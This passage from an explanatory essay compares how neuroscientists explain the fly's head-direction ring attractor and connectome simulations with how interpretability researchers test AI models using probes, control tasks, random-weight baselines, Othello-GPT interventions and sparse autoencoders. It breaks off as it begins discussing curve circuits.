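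The intervention distinguished between models of the mechanism that the recordings alone could not. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, similarly recommends treating AI models as organisms to perturb, since nobody built them to explain the brain. Wang, in *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence*, proposes a model that includes the brain's cell types and its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which. Nobody has a complete connectome for a mouse, but researchers have one for the fruit fly and have begun to build simulations from it.

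## What have building and measuring together explained in the fly brain?

A fruit fly's brain is small enough for researchers to map its wiring and to film whole groups of its cells while the fly walks. It contains a compass, a mechanism that keeps track of the direction the fly is facing, even in the dark. Theorists trying to explain recordings from rats had described this mechanism about twenty years before anyone saw it at work.

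### Heading cells in rats

In 1984 James Ranck reported cells near the rat's hippocampus that fire only when the rat's head points in a particular direction. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1995) summarises what physiologists had learned about these cells by then. A typical cell responds over a range of about 90 degrees. Its preferred compass direction is the same wherever the rat is standing, so the cell can't simply be responding to the sight of a nearby lamp, whose direction changes as the rat moves. The cells keep their preferred directions for a while after the lights go out, though these gradually drift. When something shifts one cell's preferred direction, the others shift by the same amount.

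The recordings were evidence against any explanation in which each cell responds separately to something the rat senses. They did not show what keeps the right cells firing in the dark, or how the activity moves to other cells when the rat turns.

### A ring with one bump

Skaggs and colleagues proposed a design that does both. If the cells are drawn in a circle, in order of preferred direction, cells close together excite each other and cells far apart inhibit each other. The only stable state is then a single cluster of active cells, called a bump, whose position on the circle represents the animal's heading. Theorists call such a network a ring attractor. Skaggs and colleagues did not expect the cells to lie in a circle in the brain. *Representation of spatial orientation by the intrinsic dynamics of the head-direction cell* (Zhang, 1996) developed a similar theory, in which self-motion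 moves the bump and familiar landmarks correct its position.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple version of the ring. If hⱼ is the total input to cell j and θⱼ is the direction that cell prefers, then

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + c + (1/N) Σₖ [Wⱼₖ + v sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] φ(hₖ),

where

Wⱼₖ = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ).

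N is the number of cells, τ sets how quickly they respond, and c is a constant input to all of them. The function φ converts a cell's input into its firing rate, which is zero when the input is below a threshold. J_I is negative, so it inhibits every cell equally. J_E sets the strength of the cosine part, which excites cells with similar preferences and inhibits those with opposite ones. The turning signal, v, is zero when the animal isn't turning.

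Take eight cells, 45 degrees apart. The cell for 0 degrees is firing at a rate of 2, its two neighbours are firing at 1, and the rest are silent. Before scaling by J_E/8, the cosine part gives

- the cell at 0 degrees 2 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 3.41;
- each neighbour 1.41 + 1 + 0 = 2.41;
- the cells at 90 degrees to either side 0;
- the cell at 180 degrees −3.41.

The active cells therefore excite one another and suppress the cells opposite them. With suitable values of J_E and J_I, the bump sustains itself without any outside information about direction.

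Suppose the animal turns, so that v is positive. Before scaling by v/8, the sine part adds 1.41 + 1 + 0 = 2.41 to the cell at +45 degrees, subtracts the same amount from the cell at −45 degrees, and leaves the cell at 0 unchanged. The bump grows on one side and shrinks on the other, so it moves. In a ring with very many cells, the equation gives the bump a speed of v/(τJ_E). Turning twice as fast moves the bump twice as fast, so its position is a running total of the animal's turns.

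Skaggs and colleagues also suggested which cells could supply the sine part. They added two sets of "rotation" cells, one for left turns and one for right. A right-rotation cell fires only if it receives a signal from the heading cell at its own place on the ring and a right-turn signal from the balance organs at the same time. It then excites the heading cells just to its right. Each rotation cell should therefore fire only when the rat is facing a particular direction and turning a particular way, and physiologists had already recorded cells like this in two areas of the rat's brain.

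That made the ring a good how-possibly explanation, but other explanations were still possible. For example, each heading cell might keep itself firing through its own chemistry, without input from its neighbours. Recording from a few cells at a time could hardly show which explanation was right, and nobody could measure how the rat's heading cells were connected. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reported that scientists still had no definitive evidence of where in the rat's brain such a ring might be.

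### Filming the bump

In the fly, the cells do lie in a ring. Each sends its branches into one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball inside a surrounding screen. They had genetically modified the cells to glow more brightly when active. Through a microscope, they saw a single patch of activity, about 82 degrees wide, that moved around the doughnut as the fly turned.

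When Seelig and Jayaraman replaced the single bright stripe on the screen with a complicated pattern, there was still just one bump of activity, about 85 degrees wide. With two identical stripes there was again one bump, which occasionally switched from one alignment to another. A map of what the fly could see would have shown more activity for more complicated scenes.

In the dark, the bump followed the fly's turns, with errors that built up over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes stayed in place for more than 30 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer than the glow of the cells could explain, so the memory had to be in the fly's brain and not in the measuring method.

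Researchers recording from rats had never seen the whole bump at once. But Seelig and Jayaraman did not know how the cells were connected, and they pointed out that cells that each sustained their own activity could also produce a lasting bump.

### Giving a fly a false heading

If each cell keeps itself active, switching on cells on one side of the ring should not affect those on the other. If the cells form a ring attractor, a strong enough new bump should extinguish the old one. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested these predictions with optogenetics in tethered flies that were flapping their wings. They used a laser to activate a small part of the ring, away from the existing bump. A new bump formed, and the old one faded away. When they turned the laser off, the new bump settled at a normal level of activity and either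 stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly.

Kim and colleagues used the same method to test several other explanations. One was that a bump in one place blocks visual signals on their way to the rest of the ring, without the compass cells suppressing one another. To test this, they activated two places at once, keeping the laser power constant at the first and raising it at the second. As expected if the cells compete, the second bump always suppressed the first above a certain power, even though the laser was still driving the first directly.

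A simpler "winner-take-all" circuit would also allow only one bump, but if it lost that bump, a new one could appear anywhere. The fly's bump drifted gradually through neighbouring positions. The experiment also showed that the cells are part of the compass. If they had only displayed a heading that other cells calculated, the fly's brain should have restored the original bump after the laser went off.

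The cosine rule did less well. Kim and colleagues compared it with a local rule, in which each cell excites only its near neighbours and inhibits all the others about equally. Both rules produce a single, lasting bump, so the earlier experiments could not show which was right. But under the cosine rule, making the bump jump farther takes a stronger push, whereas under the local rule the distance makes no difference. The researchers activated two spots either 90 or 180 degrees apart and found no significant difference in the laser power required. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence by itself, but the push was also smaller than the cosine rule required and about right for the local rule.

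The theorists' general idea passed a test it could easily have failed, but the most convenient equation for it is probably wrong for the fly. Learning this took both methods. The theory gave the experimenters a reason to create a second bump, and only an experiment on a fly could test which of two equations was right for the fly, since both made working compasses.

### Checking the connections

Those experiments did not show how turning moves the bump. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) found cells very like the rotation cells that Skaggs and colleagues had proposed for rats. They form two groups, one more active during left turns and the other during right turns. Each cell appears to receive signals from compass cells at one place on the ring and send signals back to a place slightly further round, clockwise for one group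 and anticlockwise for the other. The difference in activity between the groups had a correlation of 0.65 with the fly's turning speed.

*A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that stimulating the shifting cells moves the bump predictably, and that without these cells the compass can't properly track the fly's heading in the dark.

Most earlier models of this part of the brain assumed that two cells were connected if their branches overlapped under a light microscope. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, tested 70 pairings of cell types by stimulating one type and watching whether the other responded. Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, then used an electron microscope to map every connection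 in the region. The review *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* concludes that such maps confirmed the compass's basic design. They also revealed extra cell types that bring in sensory information.

The maps don't show how strong the connections are in a living fly. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* simulated the circuit from its wiring and used a program to search for connection strengths that would make it act as a ring attractor. The search succeeded, which shows that the wiring could work as a compass, but the evidence that it does comes from studies of flies.

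The fly's compass also raised a problem that did not appear in the original theory, which assumed a large number of cells. In a ring with few cells, the bump should have a limited number of resting places. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* simulated the circuits of a fly and a locust and found that the bump usually moved to the nearest resting place within three seconds of losing its input. Seelig and Jayaraman had also noticed that the bump did not follow very small or slow turns, which would be expected if it tended to stick.

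Noorman and colleagues looked for the resting places in real flies and couldn't find them. When a fly stopped walking in the dark, its bump did not drift towards particular positions, and in several flies it followed slow turns well. They then showed mathematically that a ring of N cells has N − 3 values of J_E for which the resting places vanish and the bump can stay anywhere. For six cells, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4. This result explains how a small compass could be so accurate. But a small ring is sensitive to noise and to slight errors in tuning, and the result doesn't explain how a fly would keep its connections so well tuned.

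The ring is now close to a how-actually explanation for the fly, but it is less certain for the rat. Noorman and colleagues mention evidence that the activity of mammals' heading cells also moves along a ring, but nobody has been able to measure the connections between those cells. Jeffress's network for locating sounds had a similar history, with better support in the owl than in the cat.

### A simulated brain that tastes sugar

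Researchers had a theory of the compass before they looked for its parts. With a complete wiring diagram, they can also start with the parts and see what the circuit does. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the fly's whole central brain, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections.

Each simulated neuron has a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the cells it connects to, in proportion to the number of connections between them. The voltage then leaks back towards its resting level. Shiu and colleagues took the number of connections from the wiring diagram and used predictions of each cell's chemical transmitter to decide whether the cell excites or inhibits others. They took the other settings from earlier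 studies, except for the strength of a single connection, which was the model's only free parameter. They assumed that all neurons work alike and are silent until something excites them, and they left out hormone-like signals and the shapes of the cells.

When researchers activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the activity spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled strengths, so the result must depend on the wiring.

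They also activated 106 types of cell one at a time, in the simulation and in living flies, to see which ones would extend the proboscis. The results were:

| | Proboscis extended in flies | Not extended in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most of these types don't extend the proboscis, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. It is more impressive that the model picked out 10 of the 14 types that do. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Without this set of 106, the figure was 84%.

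The best evidence comes from surprising predictions. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste cells called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these cells would make a fly less likely to feed, but that a strong taste of sugar would override them. It also predicted that cells that detect bitterness would stop the fly feeding even when the sugar was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed all three predictions, which few rival theories would have made.

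The simulation also made a correct prediction about a different behaviour, grooming the antennae. Two groups of sensory cells in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 connections and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 connections would strongly activate the neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. Someone looking only at the wiring diagram might have expected both groups to activate it.

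A complete wiring diagram did little to help Jonas and Kording explain their microprocessor. Shiu and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which cells were sensory and which were motor, and they asked about one behaviour at a time. Their simulation's failures are also informative. For example, activating a cell called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no such effect in the simulation. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, which is already silent in the simulation, so inhibiting it there changes nothing.

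### Training the numbers that nobody measured

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, asked whether knowing a circuit's function could make up for some of the missing measurements. They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring diagram supplied the connections, but not their strength, how quickly each type of cell responds or its resting voltage. They set 734 such values by training the network to work out how things were moving in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

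The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that detected motion best with the results of 26 earlier experiments. Some cells respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The median prediction of the ten versions matched the known response for all 32 cell types where experiments had established it. The versions also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of movement.

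A network with the wiring diagram but random values for the 734 numbers could still predict which cells preferred brightening and which preferred darkening, but it was poor at predicting sensitivity to direction. Trained networks with only a coarse wiring diagram also predicted poorly. So the wiring explains much of the preference for light or dark, while the direction results needed both the wiring and the training. The experiments had already been published, so these predictions were less risky than the one about Ir94e cells, but the networks could not have copied the answers during training.

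The wiring and the task together did not determine the mechanism. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 networks, it responded to upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The three groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so networks with the wrong mechanism did almost as well as those with the right one.

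The researchers found that whether T4 preferred upward or downward motion in a network depended on two types of cell that inhibit it. In the networks that got T4 backwards, these two cells' preferences for light and dark were also reversed. A single measurement showing that this T4 cell prefers upward motion in a fly is therefore enough to rule out the wrong networks and correctly predict whether the other two cells prefer light or dark. Here, measuring one cell well was more useful than further improving the network's performance.

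### Simulated flies with bodies

Neither simulation has a body, so nothing it does changes what it senses next. Lappalainen and colleagues wrote that detailed models of the fly's body had made it possible to consider simulating the whole animal. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly body that walks and flies realistically. The networks controlling it learned by imitating the movements of real flies and were not built from the fly's wiring.

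In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a simulation of the fly's brain to a simulated body. A video of lifelike behaviour is much weaker evidence than the tests by Shiu and colleagues, because Vaxenburg's simulated fly shows that a body can move realistically without a fly's brain. A better test would be to shuffle the brain's connections and see whether the behaviour is disrupted, or to silence the same cell in the simulation and in a living fly and compare the effects.

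Researchers are still mapping the fly's wiring. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, traced the connections of touch-sensitive bristles on the fly's head and found that the circuit is organised by the bristles' positions. This suggests how a fly aims its legs at the spot where something touched it. Researchers could test such a circuit in a simulated fly with legs.

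### The best model of a cat

Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener wrote in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. Like Brette's perfect recording of a piano, a second cat would explain nothing by itself. Does a simulation with 127,400 neurons explain more than a ring with eight?

Adding measured detail to a model rules out more explanations, but adding detail that modellers have to guess gives a wrong model more ways to fit the data. Shiu and colleagues had only one number to adjust, so they had little room to make their model fit what they already knew about feeding. Lappalainen and colleagues had 734 numbers to adjust, but without the wiring diagram they would have needed well over a million. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, warn that even realistic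 networks of spiking neurons leave many possibilities open. They add that simulations alone often don't reveal why a network behaves as it does, so they use simplified equations to find out.

The right amount of detail also depends on the question. The ring equation explains why a fly can't represent two headings at once, and naming every cell would not make that clearer. But the question of how a small compass avoids getting stuck doesn't arise for a ring with infinitely many cells. For Phantom, the missing detail was the activity of cells at rest, which a more exact wiring map would not have supplied.

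A large simulation can also help researchers find an explanation that involves only a few cells. Shiu and colleagues wanted to know why 78 connections were not enough for one group of antennal cells to activate the grooming neuron. In the diagram, they found three cells that receive signals from that group and probably inhibit the neuron. When they silenced those three cells in the simulation, the group activated the grooming neuron. They had not yet tested this in a fly.

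## What do correlations inside an AI model show?

People who study an artificial network want to explain the network itself, so they don't need to check their results in an animal. They can record every unit, change any of them, and rerun the same input to see what difference the change made. They can also compare the network with a hundred untrained networks of the same design, which no physiologist can do with a brain.

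If correlations can ever reveal how a system works, they should do so inside an AI model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying neural networks into those that only observe and those that intervene. One of the most common observational methods is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity.

### From a sentence to a score

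Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. They fed it sentences and recorded its internal activity at each word as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe turns that list into one score for each of 45 parts of speech:

scores = Ah + b,

where A is a grid of weights and b a list of constants. The highest score is the probe's answer. Suppose that there are only two units, with activities of 3 and 1. If the weights for "noun" are 1 and 0, and those for "verb" are 0 and 2, then with b at zero "noun" scores 3 and "verb" scores 2, so the answer is "noun". Training adjusts A and b to match labels that people have given to the words, and leaves the network itself alone. On new sentences, the probe was right for 97.2% of words.

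A property can be readable without the network using it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a tiny network that shows this. It takes in a number x and has three internal units. The first and third copy x, and the second is always 0. The output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

A probe on the first unit reads x perfectly, but that unit has a weight of zero in the output, so deleting it would not change the network's behavior.

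A probe can also find information in a trained network that doesn't help with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of text of mixed tense. Guessing would have scored 50%.

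Much of this information came from the lists of numbers that represented words at the start of training, which the researchers had taken from an earlier project. When they started with random numbers instead, the probe's accuracy on a network of this design fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, although tense was useless for the task in some of the networks they trained this way.

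### Random labels and deleted properties

A high score may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has learned. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang devised a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

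| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complicated probe can memorise almost anything, so its score of 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the simpler probe's similar score.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this check because a control task always gives a word the same label, while in the real task a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is purely to memorise the labels, so it differs from the real task in more than its random labels. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the network uses the property, so researchers have to intervene to find out.

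In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted a property from the language model BERT to see what the model could no longer do. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activity, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words. As a comparison, they removed the same number of directions at random.

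Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which was easy because it could see the word it had to predict. Deleting information about parts of speech, coarsely sorted into 12 labels, cut this to 61.9%, while the random deletion cut it only to 89.7%. So BERT was using something that the deletion had removed. A probe could also read where phrases end, with 83.1% accuracy, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which rose slightly. When the researchers hid the word BERT had to predict, the same deletion lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

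Information about where phrases end is therefore easy to read from BERT but hardly used, at least at the end of the network, where the researchers deleted it. Elazar and colleagues note that earlier layers might already have used it. The method also works badly for properties that are spread across many directions. To delete information about grammatical relations, such as which noun is a verb's subject, the researchers had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage had little to do with grammar.

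### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for how many would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people who study AI models have similar trouble, and that the equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights. In one experiment, a linear probe tried to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using BERT's activity, and other probes tried the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. If k of the random copies score at least as well as the real BERT, the probability of such a result by luck is

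p = (1 + k) / (1 + 100).

BERT passes at the usual 5% level only if at most four of the random copies match it. Every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the copies.

This result means that the probe's success isn't evidence that BERT has learned to recognise opinions, though BERT may still have done so. A random network responds differently to different words, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even though the network hasn't. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

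The third experiment concerned a well-known finding that a probe can read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activity as it processes their names. In the small model Pythia-160M, about 45% of the variation in location could already be explained by the numbers that stand for words before any layer has processed them. After these numbers passed through random layers, they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end. So the layers do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

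Correcting for luck would have removed the salmon result but not the film-review result, since the probe really can sort the reviews. The comparison with random networks works because it tests whether any network of this shape would do as well, rather than whether there is any effect at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites findings that other methods, including heat maps of which parts of a picture mattered and even some methods that intervene on the network, give plausible explanations of random networks.

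These checks are not yet routine. Much recent work finds a direction by subtracting a model's average activity on one set of prompts from its average on another, instead of training a classifier. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) says this work lacks the discipline of older research on probes.

### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which a probe led to more than a correlation. Othello is a board game for two players, black and white. Each disc a player places must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

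Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model's only task was to predict the next one. It was not given the rules or any information about the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, because a model trained without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

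They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained model but about 26% wrong on the untrained one, so its success came from something the model had learned.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding a correlation inside a model to hearing a creature call out moves while you play Othello, nearly all of them legal, and then discovering two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. The match suggests that the creature is consulting the seeds, and the obvious way to check is to swap a seed and see whether the next call changes.

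Li and colleagues did the equivalent by adjusting the model's activity in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed. They repeated this at several layers so that later layers would not restore the square's original state, and they left the model's input, the list of moves, unchanged. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they compared these with the model's top eight, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Measured against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

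The probe showed that the board was readable, and the edits showed that the model's moves depend on what the probe reads. Changing one square changed only the moves that the rules tie to that square. A model that chose its moves straight from the list would be very unlikely to respond this way, especially on boards that could never have appeared in training.

Edits can mislead too, as the tiny network with three units shows. Give it the input 1, so that its units are at 1, 0 and 1 and its output is 1. Now try to make it respond as if the input were 5, by editing only the direction in which the first two units rise together. On that direction, an input of 5 differs from an input of 1 by enough to add 2 to each unit. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is

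0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The edit works perfectly, but only by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The first unit never affects the output, and the second is never active without the edit. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the edit's success that the network keeps its input in that direction. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, mostly when researchers edited the units inside a layer. They think it is less likely with edits to the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, which is where Li and colleagues made their edits.

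### One board or many local rules?

Linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained their probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A direction that stands for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so the two cases cancel out for a linear probe trained to detect black. Failing to find a property with a probe is therefore weak evidence that it is missing. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the model's internal board just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activity, with an average of 0.10 errors.

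But late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves were readable at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that the model doesn't always work out the whole board before the moves. Editing the board still changed the moves at that stage, so they suggested that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal, and a shortcut may be enough.

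Other researchers found that the model works out the board using a collection of narrow rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an artificial neuron that earlier work had identified. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Its rule covers only that line of four squares, whereas a programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it everywhere. The neuron doesn't check who holds B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong and need correcting by other rules.

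Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that predicted its activity. In the layer where this worked best, the questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then silenced the neurons that were supposed to detect one pattern that makes a given square legal, such as a particular diagonal. Away from the centre of the board, the model all but ruled out the move in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. So the neurons do contribute to what their rules describe. But the model usually didn't rule out the move, and Singh and colleagues infer that it also uses mechanisms they haven't found.

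The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. The edits are good evidence that the model represents the board halfway through its calculation, and it could compute that representation using a large set of local rules. In Marr's terms, the rules are evidence about the algorithm. They count against the idea that the model updates its board as a person would, by applying one general rule to each move, though nobody has excluded a simpler procedure running alongside them. Trying to rebuild the mechanism from the rules found so far would test whether they are all of it.

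### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only what someone thought to look for. Single neurons are no easier to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to get round both problems with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe another network's activity using a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and the autoencoder looks for directions and non-negative strengths fᵢ that make

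‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

as small as possible, where x is the activity. The first part is the error in the description, and the second, whose importance λ sets, penalises using too many features.

Suppose two units each have an activity of 2.1, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). One description uses the first two directions at a strength of 2.1 each, for a total of 4.2. Another uses only the third, at a strength of 3. Both fit the activity exactly, but the autoencoder's penalty on total strength favors the second. The choice between them therefore comes from the penalty, not from anything the researchers have learned about the network.

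Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so it is a correlate, like a tuning curve in the microprocessor, and needs the same checks as a probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights, and another finding that the features often fail to generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists further problems, including features that duplicate one another and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

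Othello-GPT offers a fairer test of sparse autoencoders than most language models do, because researchers already know that its activity represents the board. Probes can read nearly all of the board from that activity, and the model demonstrably uses this information. In an early report from 2024, sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of the board's 180 features (three for each of the 60 playable squares).

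More recent results are better but modest. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tried to detect illegal Othello moves from how far Othello-GPT's activity shifted from one move to the next. With the raw activity, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With features from the best of eight kinds of autoencoder, it did so about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues present this as a correlation and leave it to others to test whether changing those features would make the model play illegal moves. As of late 2026, a feature from a sparse autoencoder is best treated as a suggestion about where to intervene.

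### When does a pattern count as a representation?

Engineers often call any activity between a network's input and output a representation. On that usage, even the idle first unit of the tiny network represents its input. Philosophers generally want more. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that a system's internal state represents some feature of the world or of its input if it meets four conditions:

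- the state carries information about the feature;
- the system is able to exploit that information;
- exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that persists despite small changes in circumstances, whether or not it succeeds;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The information condition has an exact meaning. If H(z) is the uncertainty about a feature z, and H(z | R) is what remains once the state R is known, then R carries

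I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R).

Suppose a disc is equally likely to be mine or yours, an uncertainty of 1 bit. A state that always indicates whose it is carries 1 bit of information, and one that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits. Any value above zero meets the condition, so the condition is very weak on its own. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A person finding their way around doesn't use that information, so the map doesn't represent the ink for them.

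A successful probe shows only that a state carries information. BERT's final layer carries information about where phrases end, but that information seems to play little part in what the model does next. For the Othello-GPT trained on random games, the edits to its internal state are evidence that the board representation plays a causal role. The model also succeeds with openings missing from its training, which suggests that its behaviour is robust. Yetman leaves open whether representations like this amount to beliefs, concepts or understanding.

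The evidence is less clear for a second version of Othello-GPT, which learned from about 112,000 championship games. Li and colleagues' probe could read its board with an error of 9.4%, far lower than for an untrained network, and the move it ranked highest was legal about 95% of the time. But Cao and colleagues report that when Vafa and colleagues tested a championship-trained model, it would accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small share of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Its behaviour is therefore not robust in Yetman's sense. This doesn't prove that the model has no representation of the board, since Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient for representation, not necessary. But the probe's low error is not a reason to think that it has one.

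## Can an account of an AI model be checked by rebuilding it?

If an account of a model is right and complete, a mechanism built from that account alone should do what the model does. Singh and colleagues found many narrow rules inside Othello-GPT, but their tests suggested that the model also uses mechanisms they missed. Someone could find out how much is missing by building a network with only the known rules and testing how well it predicts legal moves.

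*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two standards for explaining a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's activity at each layer. These standards correspond to weak and strong equivalence. Strong equivalence is much easier to check in a network than in a person because researchers can read every intermediate step in a network.

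The reconstruction also has to be simpler than the original. A copy of all the weights would meet both standards but explain nothing, like Rosenblueth and Wiener's second cat. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe understanding as a kind of compression, in which a short description reproduces a lot of data. They add that shortness isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document it came from but no easier to understand.

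### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1 is a network that names the objects in photographs. Ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how the network builds these neurons and then built their own versions.

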